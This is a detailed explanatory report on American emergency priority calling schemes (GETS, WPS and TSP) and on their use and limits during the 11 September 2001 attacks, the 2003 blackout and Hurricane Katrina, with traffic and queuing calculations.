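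The organization then names a point of contact, who decides which of its staff need GETS and requests their cards. This person must also report changes, review the monthly record of calls and confirm once a year that everyone on the list still qualifies. When GAO examined the scheme, the NCS would spend up to 90 days trying to get this confirmation from a contact, and could cancel the accounts if it received none.

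This keeps the central office small, but a card may stay active until somebody at the organization remembers to cancel it. GAO tested this with former officials whose departures were easy to verify. The NCS had closed the accounts of former members of Congress, as its procedures required. But of 15 people who had recently headed federal departments and agencies, four still had working accounts, which the NCS closed after GAO pointed them out. The sample was small and not random, but a cabinet secretary's departure should be easier to notice than a county engineer's.

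Abuse seems to be rare. Carriers look for signs of it, such as one PIN being used on several telephones at once or unusually long calls. In 2008, carriers and the NCS flagged 45 cases, and the NCS concluded that all were legitimate, mostly tests and exercises.

The number of users more than quadrupled between 2001 and 2009, and the mix changed:

| Type of organization | PINs, September 2001 | Subscribers, April 2009 |
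|---|---|---|
| Federal | 39,639 | 104,391 |
| State | 5,927 | 25,969 |
| Local | 4,780 | 48,348 |
| Industry | 2,308 | 47,509 |
| Tribal and other | not listed | 1,397 |
| Total | 52,654 | 227,614 |

The federal share of users fell from three-quarters to less than half, while industry's share rose from 4% to 21%. The NCS estimated that 2 to 10 million people did work that might qualify, and it thought the network could support 2 million users. The 2009 total was well short of both figures.

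GAO found this spare capacity somewhat reassuring, and reasoned that even fraudulent calls would do little harm. But a national total is not a very good guide to congestion in one city. If 2,000 card holders each made one three-minute call an hour over the same group of 100 trunks, they would generate 100 erlangs, and the priority queue would grow without limit. This is an extreme case, because a large city has many trunk groups. But it is more likely than it used to be, because CISA now advises all firefighters, rescue workers and police officers to enrol, whatever their rank, along with executives, media staff and department heads in 16 economic sectors. After an earthquake, many of them would be trying to call from the same place at the same time.

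## 11 September 2001: priority on landlines, none on mobile phones

On the morning of 11 September 2001, an official with a GETS card could get priority on most American landlines, and carriers had TSP codes on file showing whose circuits to repair first. Nobody could get priority on a mobile phone, although the FCC had authorized it 14 months earlier. The attacks on New York and Washington therefore tested networks with and without priority on the same day.

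### Congestion in the morning, the worst damage in the afternoon

The first plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. Within minutes, calls were overloading the networks in New York and Washington, according to the National Communications System. The collapse of the towers that morning destroyed two Verizon facilities that handled the complex's calls, but Verizon's main exchange for the area, at 140 West Street, kept working until about 5 p.m. Then a third building, 7 World Trade Center, fell against it, tore out part of a wall and crashed into the underground vault where the cables entered. Broken water mains and runoff from firefighting flooded the basements.

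Paul Crotty, who ran Verizon's business in New York and Connecticut, described the damage at a March 2002 hearing, the record of which was printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Nation's Wireline and Wireless Communications Infrastructure in Light of September 11th* (2005). The building's four switches could serve a city the size of Cincinnati. Verizon lost 300,000 voice lines, 3.6 million data circuits and ten cellular towers. Lower Manhattan also lost power, because 7 World Trade Center had contained two electrical substations.

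So for most of the working day, callers in New York faced congestion on a largely intact network. The Pentagon's internal telephone system never went down, so congestion was probably the main problem there throughout.

Carriers measured the surge in different ways:

| Carrier and place | What it counted | Level compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, New York City and Washington | Calls over the whole day | 2 times |
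| Verizon, mobile network nationwide | Traffic at the peak of the day | 1.5 to 2 times |
| AT&T Wireless, Manhattan | Traffic | Up to 2.5 times |
| AT&T Wireless, parts of New York City | Call attempts | 4.6 times |
| Cingular, Washington area, 10 to 11 a.m. | Call attempts | 5 times |
| Cingular, a New Jersey switch, 10 to 11 a.m. | Call attempts | 11 times |
| British Telecom, calls to the United States | Call attempts at the peak | 60 times |

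The Verizon figures come from a statement the company issued on 11 September, and the AT&T Wireless figures come from the Senate hearing. Cingular's figures appear in EC&M's *Cingular Network Congestion Update* (2001), and British Telecom's in The Philippine Star's *Telecom traffic goes through roof overnight* (2001). The Cingular bulletin is dated 18 September but describes the height of the crisis, so its figures are presumably for the morning of the 11th.

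The rows differ so much mainly because they measure different things. A network can't carry more traffic than it has room for, but attempts can keep rising as people redial. Cingular counted an attempt every time somebody pressed "send", whether or not the call went through.

A network can carry twice the normal number of calls in a day if the calls are spread out enough. A normal day's traffic is about eight times that of the busy hour, so a network that ran at its busy-hour load for 24 hours would carry three times a normal day's traffic. The trouble on 11 September was that so many people called at once. Crotty said the difficulties were largely under control by the close of business, before most of the repair work had begun.

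### What ordinary callers met

No carrier seems to have published a completion rate for ordinary landline calls that day. Verizon said only that many people calling into or out of the two cities heard a "fast busy" signal, which means the network was busy rather than the person at the other end.

The earlier example of 100 trunks gives a rough idea of the chance that a call gets through. If the group normally carries 80 erlangs, an ordinary attempt succeeds about one time in four at five times the normal load, and one time in nine at eleven times. A mobile call needs a free radio channel as well as a free trunk. If both are equally crowded and the chances are independent, the success rates fall to about 6% and 1%. Gregson's *Priority access capability on fast track in U.S* quotes a similar estimate from Richard Clarke, then President Bush's new adviser on cyber security, who said that completion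 can fall "well below 5 percent" when mobile networks are severely congested. He was describing such congestion in general, not reporting a measurement from New York.

Carriers also blocked some calls on purpose. British Telecom used call-gapping, which stops some calls at the caller's local switch. In the United States, the landline network blocked calls into the two cities to leave room for emergency and outgoing calls, according to eWeek's *Phone Nets On Call* (2001). A call from Ohio to Manhattan was therefore less likely to get through than a call from Manhattan to Ohio.

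Nextgov's *Government calls get through* reported, citing officials at Sprint and WorldCom, that TSP had caused the apparent outages by restricting the number of lines available to average citizens in an emergency. That seems to be a mistake, since TSP gives priority to individual circuits, not to calls on the shared trunks. Heavy demand and the carriers' usual controls are enough to explain the busy signals.

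### How many calls GETS completed

Two sources give different counts of GETS calls. The NCS reported more than 10,000 calls in New York and Washington, with over 95% completed on landline networks. Route Fifty's 2003 trade report *Blackout is first test for emergency wireless telecom* says that 1,500 cardholders made more than 18,000 calls after the attacks, with 95% completed.

The two counts probably cover different periods. Brenton Greene, the NCS's deputy manager, said the first 10,000 calls were made in the "crucial hours" after the attacks, according to Route Fifty's *Disaster net met 9-11 comm need*. Nextgov reported thousands of calls a day during the week that followed, which would have taken the total past 18,000 within days. The larger count may also include calls outside the two cities.

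The figure of 1,500 is less certain. Greene said that the NCS distributed 1,500 cards, but according to the 2003 report, 1,500 cardholders made the calls. It would be a coincidence if both were true, so one may be a garbled version of the other. If the 2003 version is right, callers averaged about 12 calls each, and fewer than 3% of the PINs that existed that month were used.

The 95% completion rate is good evidence that GETS worked, but it has limitations. It comes from the agency that ran the scheme, and it probably leaves out people who never reached GETS, such as a caller whose hotel switchboard rejected the 710 area code. It also doesn't show how GETS would perform at its design limit of eight times normal capacity. Some international and long-distance routes may have been that crowded, but Verizon's landline and mobile calls only doubled over the day.

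The gain over ordinary calling is harder to estimate. At twice the normal load, an ordinary caller on the example trunk group would get through about 62% of the time, and two or three redials would usually be enough. GETS probably made the most difference in the first few hours and for calls into the two cities. Carriers were limiting calls into those cities, but GETS calls are exempt from such limits.

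### Officials without a card, or without the habit of using it

Many of the people who qualified for GETS either had no card or had forgotten about it. Between 11 and 30 September, the NCS issued more than 1,000 emergency PINs, and agencies handed out others from their own stockpiles. Recipients of the NCS's PINs included the FBI, the National Security Council, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's national command centre, and the director of the National Security Agency and his immediate staff. The White House had originally wanted GETS for almost exactly these users.

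This doesn't mean that 1,000 people had been trying to call and failing. The FBI presumably had some cards already, and an agency that sends hundreds of staff to a disaster site will want more. But although federal users already held most of the PINs, too few of the agency staff who needed one had one.

The officials who did have cards needed reminding to use them. Greene and his staff spent the first hours phoning and emailing key people in government to tell them to use GETS, Nextgov reported, and usage rose as word spread. Some of these reminders therefore went over the same congested network that the service was meant to bypass.

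Late enrolment was possible because the carriers' switches already had the features, so giving one more person priority only required adding a new number to a database.

### Reopening the markets

TSP met a different need, because many of its users had lost their offices as well as their lines. Restoration priority could not help users whose buildings were destroyed, since they needed lines somewhere else. Between 11 and 30 September, the NCS received 552 TSP provisioning requests from 46 organizations, all for new circuits. The Federal Reserve Board made 83 of them, the FBI made 74, and the Port Authority of New York, which had built the World Trade Center, made 53. Together these were 38% of the total.

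The count doesn't show how quickly carriers met the requests. The NCS said that TSP played "a vital role" in bringing Wall Street back online, and the Federal Reserve's 83 requests suggest that it helped the financial system. Verizon gave TSP a much smaller part in its account of the same week, and Crotty mentioned it only to say that the company had complied with the FCC's guidelines. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that Verizon's first priority was emergency services and government agencies, and its second was to get the New York Stock Exchange and the Mercantile Exchange open on 17 September. A New York City official, Agostino Cangemi, testified that the president had made the stock exchange a priority.

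Verizon ran its Broad Street exchange on diesel generators for up to 12 days. It rerouted or rebuilt the high-capacity data circuits that had passed through West Street, moved more than 150,000 telephone numbers to equipment in other buildings, and set up 1.5 million lines and 2 million data circuits in six days. On 17 September, the stock exchange traded more than two billion shares, a record.

The 552 requests were very few compared with 3.5 million lines and circuits, even if some requests covered several circuits. TSP could determine which job a crew did first, but it couldn't supply the crews, the equipment or an undamaged building to work in. Verizon had the staff and spare capacity of a national company, and its competitors and suppliers lent it more.

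A TSP code also did not get technicians past police lines. AT&T Wireless told the committee that access to the site was perhaps its biggest obstacle. The police might let its equipment in during the morning, and the fire marshal would turn the same equipment away a few hours later. Verizon and the electricity company apparently had less trouble because officials regarded them as utilities. Some nearby towns wanted AT&T Wireless to go through full zoning proceedings before it parked temporary cell sites there.

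### The city's own arrangement

New York City had its own scheme, the Mutual Aid and Restoration Consortium. The city set it up in the early 1990s as a contract among local telecommunications companies and made membership a condition of its broadband franchises. According to Cangemi, the consortium had declined because of competition among the companies. But the city still got the 40 largest carriers on a conference call by early on 12 September, and then held two calls a day.

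On these calls, the city's Office of Emergency Management, whose headquarters had been in 7 World Trade Center, told the carriers which sites mattered most. The carriers offered to take on whichever jobs they could do quickest. The city also got the carriers' staff and generator fuel trucks through the police cordon. Cangemi thought the carriers could not have worked out the city's priorities otherwise, because everyone was calling them at once. The mobile carriers joined the calls but weren't members.

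City Hall had lost its telephones because about 50,000 of the city government's lines, serving more than 30 critical buildings, ran through the West Street exchange. Time Warner Telecom, a Verizon competitor, pulled a fibre cable into City Hall and installed 300 lines in under 48 hours. Its chief executive, Larissa Herda, said the job would normally take weeks or months because of permits, but would have taken only a few hours if the cable had already been in the building.

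Customers who had arranged separate routes in advance did best. Verizon said that the city's 911 system, which had automatic backup, didn't miss a call, and that its optical network immediately rerouted 90,000 data circuits. Time Warner Telecom had a fibre cut in Manhattan, but none of its customers lost service, because its cables run in rings and traffic can go round the other way. Many downtown businesses found that they had no such protection. Cangemi said they had assumed that paying AT&T or MCI WorldCom bought them a redundant service, and hadn't understood that everything depended on one local exchange.

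### Mobile phones without priority

Firefighters, police officers and officials away from their desks depended on radios and mobile phones. Arlington County's review of the Pentagon response, summarized in the Herald-Standard's *Report lauds response to Pentagon calls for better communication*, found that mobile phones didn't work there in the hours after the attack and that the radio channels were overloaded. Pagers worked best, but most firefighters didn't carry them. In the first few hours, messengers on foot were at times the most reliable way to communicate. The review recommended giving rescue workers priority on mobile networks.

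According to RCR Wireless News' *#TBT*, Nextel's two-way dispatch service got messages through when its ordinary mobile calls failed, because dispatch didn't depend on the public telephone network. In New York, many emergency workers relied on text messages and satellite phones instead.

The mobile carriers tried to help by handing out phones. AT&T Wireless gave more than 5,000 to about 50 organizations, including the Red Cross and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The phones had no priority feature, so they competed with every other phone on the network and added to the load. The company kept its New York switches from crashing by turning off features such as caller ID and fraud detection, a mild form of service degradation.

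It also added capacity. On 12 September, it asked the FCC for permission to use another company's idle radio spectrum and received approval the same day. By 27 September, the new channels and temporary cell sites gave Manhattan room for almost 5,000 more simultaneous calls. That was fast for the industry, but the congestion had been worst on the first morning.

Priority would probably have helped most at the Pentagon, where the main problem was too many calls. It would have helped less in lower Manhattan after five o'clock, because priority can't get a call through a cell site that is cut off from the network. By that evening, 47 of AT&T Wireless's cell sites were out of service, largely because 45 of its sites connected to the rest of the network through the West Street exchange.

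### Fourteen months with a rule and no service

NSTAC recommended in 1995 that emergency users get priority on mobile networks, and the NCS asked the FCC for rules the same year. The FCC adopted them in July 2000 but made participation voluntary, and by September 2001 no American carrier had offered the service.

NSTAC's *Wireless Task Force Report* (2002) gives several reasons for the lack of priority on mobile phones. The government had not provided enough money, the technology had limits, and carriers weren't sure how far the FCC's rule protected them from claims of unreasonable preference. NSTAC concluded that the rule protected them as fully as the landline schemes did, but it asked the president to confirm this, and its members did not all agree on the recommendation.

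Carriers also feared losing customers. If the public learned that one company connected officials first, some customers might switch to a rival for fear that their own calls would fail in an emergency. The first company to offer priority would bear this risk alone, while its rivals could wait and lose nothing. NSTAC thought the problem would disappear if many carriers offered priority together, but because the rule was voluntary, no carrier had a reason to start.

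The government had bought GETS, the landline priority service, without waiting for an FCC rule. By 11 September 2001, it had settled most of the legal question about mobile priority but had not yet bought the service.

After the attacks, the White House and the NCS asked carriers to introduce priority for mobile calls quickly. The industry's trade association proposed to give 500 officials priority within 60 days and 50,000 by the end of 2002. On 10 October, the NCS issued a request for proposals that called for service to start in Washington by 10 December, with New York and Salt Lake City to follow. The carriers missed that date, partly because of an FCC rule that required users to request priority for each call. The feature that the carrier VoiceStream could offer soonest instead gave priority to every call from an authorized phone. The FCC waived the requirement on 3 April 2002, and VoiceStream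 started the service in Washington and New York that May.

John Graves, who ran the priority programmes, later told eWeek that VoiceStream (later T-Mobile) and then Cingular had provided priority service in the two cities within two months. NSTAC's date of May 2002 is more likely to be right, because it wrote its report that August. If so, the first working service came eight months after the attacks and 22 months after the FCC's rule.

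The attacks also gave carriers an argument for limiting priority. Gloria Harris of AT&T Wireless reminded the senators that a mobile call had told passengers on one of the hijacked planes what was happening, and that the plane had probably been heading for the White House or the Capitol. Those passengers were ordinary customers whom no priority scheme would have listed in advance. She supported giving emergency workers the next free channel, provided carriers also reserved some capacity for the public.

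## WPS: priority calling on mobile networks

A mobile call uses the same trunks as a landline call, but it first needs a radio channel between the phone and a nearby tower. Each tower site serves a small area, called a cell, and has few channels. Zhou and Beard, in a study of emergency calls on public mobile networks, give about 50 as typical. When an explosion or an earthquake fills a cell with callers, the channels run out, however many trunks lie behind the tower. GETS can't help, because a GETS caller on a mobile phone competes for a channel like everyone else and gets priority only when the call reaches the wider telephone network.

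A mobile call can also fail at an earlier stage than a landline call, because the phone must first send the tower a short request over a signalling channel that every phone in the cell shares. If congestion on that channel blocks the request, the network can't identify the caller and so can't give the call priority. WPS originally addressed only the shortage of channels for the calls themselves.

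### Queuing or reserved channels

Before any carrier offered mobile priority, the National Communications System (NCS) simulated several ways of providing it. Young (1999), in *Channel Reservation vs. PACA Queuing*, compared queuing with two forms of reservation. Static reservation sets aside a fixed group of channels for priority callers. Dynamic reservation holds back one channel at a time and, when a priority caller takes it, reserves the next one to come free. The simulated cell received one call attempt every second for 10,000 seconds, and Young averaged five runs at each setting. These are the shares of priority calls that got a channel:

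| Priority share of attempts | Longest call | Queuing | Dynamic reservation | Static reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 minutes | 100% | 94% | 83% |
| 1% | 25 minutes | Nearly 100% | 70% | 50% |
| 25% | 5 minutes | 75% | Not stated | About 33% |

Queuing did best because callers who just miss a free channel keep their place instead of redialling. But when a quarter of call attempts had priority, priority calls seem to have taken 96% of the channels. Queuing alone therefore protects public access only when there are few priority callers.

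The simulated traffic was heavier than real traffic, and the simulation covered only the radio step. Young found the results consistent with earlier studies that used more realistic traffic and concluded that getting a radio channel is the main obstacle to completing a call in a crowded mobile network.

### Dialling *272

Unlike a GETS card, WPS is tied to a particular phone. The emergency manager in the earlier example has to subscribe with a carrier that offers WPS and apply through an agency his state has designated. That agency recommends a priority level. Federal employees apply through their own agencies. The Department of Homeland Security approves the request and authorizes the carrier to turn on WPS, and the carrier can't add anyone on its own.

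When the network is crowded, a WPS user dials *272 before the number. The user doesn't need a PIN, because the network recognizes the phone. If no channel is free, the mobile switching centre, which connects calls for a group of towers, puts the request in a queue. In 2002, NSTAC described the queue as ordered by priority level, then by the time of the call. When a channel comes free, the first caller in the queue gets it.

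His carrier includes his priority level in the message that sets up the call, so the long-distance and destination networks can give the call priority too. If he is calling another mobile phone and no channel is free at that end either, the receiving network queues the call again, according to his level, and drops it if no channel comes free in time. The person he is calling apparently doesn't need WPS.

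The NCS's target for the initial service was at least a 95% chance of getting a channel within about 30 seconds. Its target for the full service was at least a 90% chance of completing the call, provided every network along the route had the priority features.

In 2022, the FCC dropped its rule that users must request priority for each call, after the Department of Homeland Security complained that the rule slowed emergency response. AT&T had wanted to keep it so that calls would work reliably across carriers' networks. Users still dial *272, according to CISA's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)*.

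### The five levels

GETS treats all its users alike, but WPS ranks them. The FCC gives these examples:

| Level | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Executive leaders and policy makers | The president, the secretary of defense, governors, mayors, and their staff |
| 2 | Disaster response and military command | Emergency managers, National Guard leaders, intelligence and diplomatic staff |
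| 3 | Public health, safety and law enforcement | Police, firefighters, ambulance crews, hospital staff |
| 4 | Public services, utilities and public welfare | Power, water, transport, communications and financial companies |
| 5 | Disaster recovery | Shelter organizers, medical recovery teams, detailed damage assessors |

Level 1 also includes a limited number of technicians essential to restoring the mobile networks. The emergency manager would normally be at level 2, behind the mayor but ahead of the police.

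Ranking priority callers matters more on mobile networks than on landlines because fewer channels serve each group of callers. With 50 channels and three-minute calls, a channel comes free every 3.6 seconds on average, compared with every 1.8 seconds on a group of 100 trunks. Ranking matters most if priority callers can use only some of the freed channels, because their queue can then become much longer.

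The levels originally covered fewer people. The FCC's *Priority Access Service* (2000) limited WPS to key personnel and leaders, and said it was "not intended for use by all emergency service personnel". For example, Level 3 covered fire and police commanders. In 2022, the FCC removed those limits and added hospital and financial staff, whom the Department of Homeland Security was already admitting to WPS.

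### How much the public keeps

The 2000 rules limited priority calling to protect ordinary callers. Priority callers had to wait for the next free channel, because the service did not preempt calls in progress. The FCC has expressly allowed carriers to use preemption since 2022. Users were supposed to invoke priority only when congestion blocked their calls, and to keep priority calls short. Organizations had to request the lowest suitable priority level for as few phones as possible.

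The FCC also required carriers to keep "a reasonable amount" of spectrum available for public use at all times. It retained this requirement in 2022 but has never specified an amount. The usual figure, at least 75% of channels for the public, comes from an agreement between the government and the carriers. Zhou and Beard attribute it to a 2002 study by Nyquetek, a company that evaluated queuing methods for WPS.

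The effect of a 25% limit on priority calls depends on how the carrier enforces it. If a cell has 50 channels, all busy, and calls average three minutes, it can carry 1,000 calls an hour, and the limit would leave at least 750 for the public. One simple way to enforce the limit is to offer every fourth channel that becomes free to priority callers and the rest to the public.

A priority turn then comes up every 14.4 seconds on average. A caller who joins the queue at a random moment waits about 9 seconds for the next turn. This is more than half of 14.4 because the gaps vary and he is more likely to arrive during a long one. Each priority caller ahead of him adds another 14.4 seconds. If priority callers generate $A_p$ erlangs of traffic, the average number ahead of him is $A_pW/180$, so the average wait in seconds is

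$$W = 9 + 14.4\,\frac{A_pW}{180} = \frac{9}{1 - A_p/12.5}.$$

| Priority calls per hour | Average wait with no limit | Average wait with every fourth channel |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.8 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 100 | 4.0 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 200 | 4.5 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 300 | 5.1 seconds | Grows without limit |

The calculation assumes that ordinary callers are always waiting and that priority callers never hang up while waiting. It also leaves out the five priority levels, which would shorten the wait for some priority callers and lengthen it for others. Even so, it shows that a strict rotation slows priority callers even when they are well within their share. At 100 calls an hour, they would use only a tenth of the channels but wait almost four times as long as they would without the limit.

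Zhou and Beard proposed a scheme that avoids most of this drawback. The switch serves priority callers first while their traffic stays below a threshold, and gives the public more of the free channels only when priority traffic exceeds it. With the threshold at 25%, the caller in the second row would wait about 4 seconds, and the public would still keep its 75% if priority demand tripled. The FCC's wording allows each carrier to choose its own threshold.

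A quarter of a cell's capacity doesn't serve many people. NSTAC cites a study of a medium-sized market, such as Baton Rouge, by the NCS and the mobile industry's trade association. An average cell site there had 54 to 108 channels on CDMA, one of the main mobile technologies of the time. Reserving 25% of them for emergency users would support between 45 and 100 of those users. Newer networks can carry more calls, but a large emergency may still bring hundreds of police officers and firefighters to an area covered by a few cells.

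### Satellite phones, one carrier, then the country

The carriers' features still weren't ready for the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City in February 2002, so the NCS used satellite phones that could also connect to Verizon's mobile network. It also added trunks and moved users away from congested areas. CISA (2023), marking the service's 20th anniversary, counts this as the original deployment of WPS. At the time, NSTAC called it a temporary "WPS-like solution", which seems more accurate because the arrangement mostly avoided the crowded mobile network.

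That May, VoiceStream (later T-Mobile) started an interim service in Washington and New York that gave calls priority on the radio channels, but only at the caller's end, so a call could still fail further along the route. The NCS supplied the phones, according to RCR Wireless News.

Carriers weren't sure that the FCC's legal protection covered an interim service that departed from its rules, or priority at the receiving end, which the rules didn't mention. Manufacturers wanted to know whether the rules protected them too. The NCS's lawyers and the FCC's leadership thought the protection was sufficient for carriers. Some NSTAC members didn't want to ask the president to confirm this because they feared that the FCC would then reopen the rules for public comment.

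The liability protection still mattered 20 years later. Most of the companies that commented on the FCC's 2022 review preferred to replace the rules with contracts, as in GETS. CISA replied that carriers would be unlikely to offer priority without that protection, and the FCC kept the rules.

Users paid for the service, which in 2003 cost $10 to activate a phone, $4.50 a month and 75 cents a minute. The government paid for the changes to the networks, so the rollout depended on federal budgets. The NCS postponed work on CDMA, which Verizon Wireless and Sprint used, because it expected Congress to cut its funding.

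The NCS officially launched WPS in several other East Coast cities in January 2003, and planned to cover 95% of the population by the end of that year. But CSRIC's *Priority Services* (2017), a report by an FCC advisory council, dates full deployment to 2006 on Nextel's network and on GSM, the technology T-Mobile used, and to 2009 on CDMA. Until then, an official's access to priority depended partly on his carrier.

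*Homeland Security and Wireless Telecommunications* (Guttman-McCabe, Mushahwar and Murck, 2005) presents WPS as a model of partnership between government and industry. It points out that WPS was working less than a year after the government requested it, while the mandatory programmes for locating emergency callers and for wiretapping took much longer. Guttman-McCabe worked for the mobile industry's trade association, which preferred voluntary schemes.

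Their figure is right if it counts from October 2001 to the interim service. But full deployment came 14 years after the NCS first asked for rules, and no carrier offered the service until the government paid for it after the attacks. Money and political pressure therefore probably deserve much of the credit.

### The blackout of August 2003

WPS had its first real test in August 2003, when the power grid failed across much of the northeastern United States and parts of Canada. T-Mobile was still the only carrier offering WPS and had about 2,900 subscribers to it. They made 55 priority calls in the New York City area, while GETS users made more than 1,800 calls, according to Route Fifty. WPS was available in New York, Cleveland and Detroit, but only where T-Mobile's towers had power.

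WPS users made about two calls for every 100 subscribers nationwide, and GETS users made about the same number for every 100 cards. Many subscribers were presumably nowhere near the blackout, so the small number of WPS calls doesn't mean that people with WPS were reluctant to use it.

The blackout showed that WPS could work across a large region on a strained network, but the 55 calls were too few to show whether it could handle heavy demand. At three minutes each, they would have occupied a single channel for less than three hours in total. When Route Fifty reported on the blackout, the NCS was still collecting data on how many priority calls got through.

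### From 2,900 phones to more than 606,000

These counts come from Route Fifty, NSTAC's *Wireless Priority Service*, CSRIC, the Office of Emergency Communications (2015) and the FCC:

| Date | WPS users or active phones |
|---|---|
| August 2003 | About 2,900 |
| January 2008 | 69,040 |
| 2010 | 105,570 |
| 2015 | More than 125,000 |
| 2016 | 140,015 |
| 2022 | More than 606,000 |

CISA doesn't routinely publish the number of WPS users, and the 2022 figure seems to be the latest available. By then, WPS had overtaken GETS, which had about 330,600 card holders.

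Between 2010 and 2016, the number of federal users barely changed, at about 74,000. Industry and non-government users more than doubled to 35,814, and local government users nearly doubled to 19,758. The total grew by about 5% a year, and CSRIC didn't expect much faster growth without a major event, a change in policy or a new capability.

WPS enrolment then more than quadrupled in six years. The removal of fees may partly explain the growth. Hill reported in *NTIA asks FCC to update Wireless Priority Service* (2018) that Verizon and AT&T had stopped charging extra for priority, so an organization that had to justify a monthly fee for every phone could now enrol its whole staff. If it did contribute, the fees had been limiting demand for WPS, much as the FCC expected TSP's charges to limit demand for priority repairs.

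### When the network never hears the request

Phones use the shared signalling channel to request calls and to register with the network, which records each phone's location and subscriber. They transmit without knowing when others will, and if two messages arrive at once, the tower may not be able to read either.

A standard simplified model, slotted ALOHA, shows how quickly this can go wrong. Divide time into slots, each long enough for one message, and suppose the phones in a cell send an average of $G$ messages per slot at random. A message gets through only if no other phone uses its slot, which has a probability of $e^{-G}$. The number that get through per slot is therefore

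$$S = Ge^{-G}.$$

The channel delivers the most messages when phones send an average of one per slot, and 37% of them succeed. At four per slot, fewer than 2% succeed, and the channel delivers only a fifth of its maximum. Radio channels for calls stay full when demand rises eightfold, but a signalling channel can deliver fewer messages as more people try to use it. Each failed request also leads to another attempt. Real networks have ways to limit the damage, such as making phones wait a random time before trying again, but a priority caller without special treatment would still compete with everyone else.

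The FCC's 2022 order cites three emergencies, put forward on behalf of the Department of Homeland Security, that reinforced the need for priority signalling. They are the Los Angeles earthquake of July 2008, the Virginia earthquake of August 2011, which people felt in Washington, and the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. In each case, a great many people tried to use their phones within minutes. The order doesn't give the number of priority calls that failed, but some must have gone through in Boston, because CSRIC says WPS provided critical communications there.

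The NCS began developing a remedy with mobile network equipment makers in July 2008. The Los Angeles earthquake struck on the 29th of that month, so it probably did not prompt the project. The remedy, Enhanced Overload Performance, deals with overload from three sources: messages from phones to towers, messages that towers send to find phones, and processing on the network's own computers. It was in full use on the CDMA networks by April 2015, two years after the Boston bombing. Some carriers that used UMTS, a rival third-generation technology, added a similar feature that year.

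Fourth-generation (LTE) networks have standard features that deal with the problem more directly. CSRIC lists two that the Department of Homeland Security expected to use for WPS. With access class barring, a tower tells ordinary phones to hold back some of their requests, which leaves room on the signalling channel for others. With high priority access, a phone marks its request so that a busy tower is less likely to reject it. Both work only if the phone has its special status before it sends anything, because the tower can't sort messages it hasn't received.

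The priority has to be in place before the user dials *272. Verizon's *Voice Priority* says that WPS now "always provides priority access" to the company's LTE radio network. The FCC expressly authorized priority signalling in 2022 but left it optional. Some carriers were already providing it under contract with the Department of Homeland Security.

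## Hurricanes from Katrina to Helene, and how performance is measured

A hurricane can leave callers with no network at all, whereas most callers on 11 September 2001 faced networks that were crowded but still working. It cuts power over a wide area, floods telephone exchanges and pulls down cables, and the people who still have service crowd onto what is left of the network. But a hurricane gives several days' warning, so officials can hand out cards and move equipment before it arrives.

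### What Katrina put out of service

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. *Statement of Dr. Peter M. Fonash* (2006), testimony to a Senate committee by the NCS's deputy manager, gives the affected area as about 90,000 square miles, compared with 1,500 for Hurricane Charley the year before. The Federal Register (2006) printed the FCC's summary of the damage, and Converge Digest's *Hurricane Katrina* (2005) reported the figures from a special FCC meeting in Atlanta in mid-September.

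| Part of the network | Damage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customer phone lines | More than 3 million out of service | Federal Register |
| Lines still out on 14 September | About 15% of those lost | Converge Digest |
| Telephone exchanges | Dozens damaged or destroyed | Federal Register |
| Exchanges on generator power | More than 180 | Fonash |
| Poles and cables | 11,000 poles, 26,000 spans of cable and 22,000 lines to buildings down | Converge Digest |
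| Cell sites | More than 1,000 out of service | Federal Register |
| Emergency (911) call centres | More than 35 out of service at the height of the storm | Federal Register |

Other counts of the cell sites are higher. GAO gives about 1,500 and Fonash up to 2,000, perhaps because they include sites that lost power but were otherwise intact. Some Louisiana parishes had no 911 service for weeks.

The carriers repeatedly told the NCS that they needed fuel, protection for their crews, and access to their sites. No priority scheme provides any of these, so the NCS's coordinating centre, where government and company staff work side by side, did a good deal of other work. It arranged for US marshals and FBI agents to guard the most important communications building in New Orleans and escort its fuel trucks. It also gave the local carrier satellite images showing which areas were still under water,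 so it could decide where to start.

### Priority calls on what was left

West Jefferson Medical Center, a New Orleans hospital, still had working telephones after the storm, but its outgoing trunks were jammed. The local phone company had lost two exchanges, which pushed more traffic onto the rest, and the hospital had lost its main long-distance carrier. The hospital's telecommunications director said in HMP Global Learning Network's *It's Hurricane Season Again* (2006) that without GETS the hospital would have been cut off from the state's emergency operations centre in Baton Rouge. Staff were still using GETS weeks later to order supplies by fax.

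The storm's damage had caused congestion, which is the problem that GETS can solve. Hurricane officials in Florida had the same experience a few days earlier, when Katrina crossed the south of the state on its way to the Gulf.

The number of GETS calls varies by source. HMP Global Learning Network reports that NCS officials documented over 32,000 completed calls in the first 12 days, with a completion rate of 95%. GAO gives the same rate for that period but lower numbers, with 27,058 of 28,556 attempts completed. The larger figure may mistakenly count attempts on both GETS and WPS, which total 32,340.

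Either way, the load was tiny. If those 32,340 calls averaged three minutes each, fewer than six were in progress nationwide at a typical moment. The peaks were certainly higher, but priority calling can't have taken much capacity from the public.

WPS users attempted 3,784 calls and completed 89% of them. The NCS called this the first large-scale test of WPS, a reasonable description given that GAO lists only 116 attempts for the 2003 blackout.

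### Repair crews at the checkpoints

The NCS processed 3,270 TSP provisioning requests for Katrina, about six times as many as after 11 September. It processed 121 for Hurricane Rita, which struck the Texas and Louisiana coast on 24 September. Fonash said that the Katrina circuits supported emergency responders, hospitals and the military. He didn't say how long the carriers took to install them, so the number of requests is a better measure of demand for TSP than of its performance.

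Crews often could not reach the circuits. Louisiana issued passes to telecommunications workers, but a pass that worked at one checkpoint might not work at the next. GAO reports that some workers carried several sets of credentials and letters from federal, state and local officials, and that nobody was sure which agency had the authority to issue them. Curfews caused further delays. Carriers had complained about access since Hurricane Hugo in 1989, and AT&T Wireless had the same trouble in Manhattan in 2001.

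TSP requires carriers to put a hospital's line first, but doesn't require local police to let the carriers' repair crews through. The NCS later worked with Georgia and Louisiana on standard access procedures and began to catalogue other states' rules.

### Who hadn't signed up

In January 2006, the FCC's chairman appointed an independent panel to review Hurricane Katrina's effect on communications. The panel's *Report and Recommendations to the Federal Communications Commission* (2006) lists "limited use of available priority communications services" among the problems, and names GETS, WPS and TSP.

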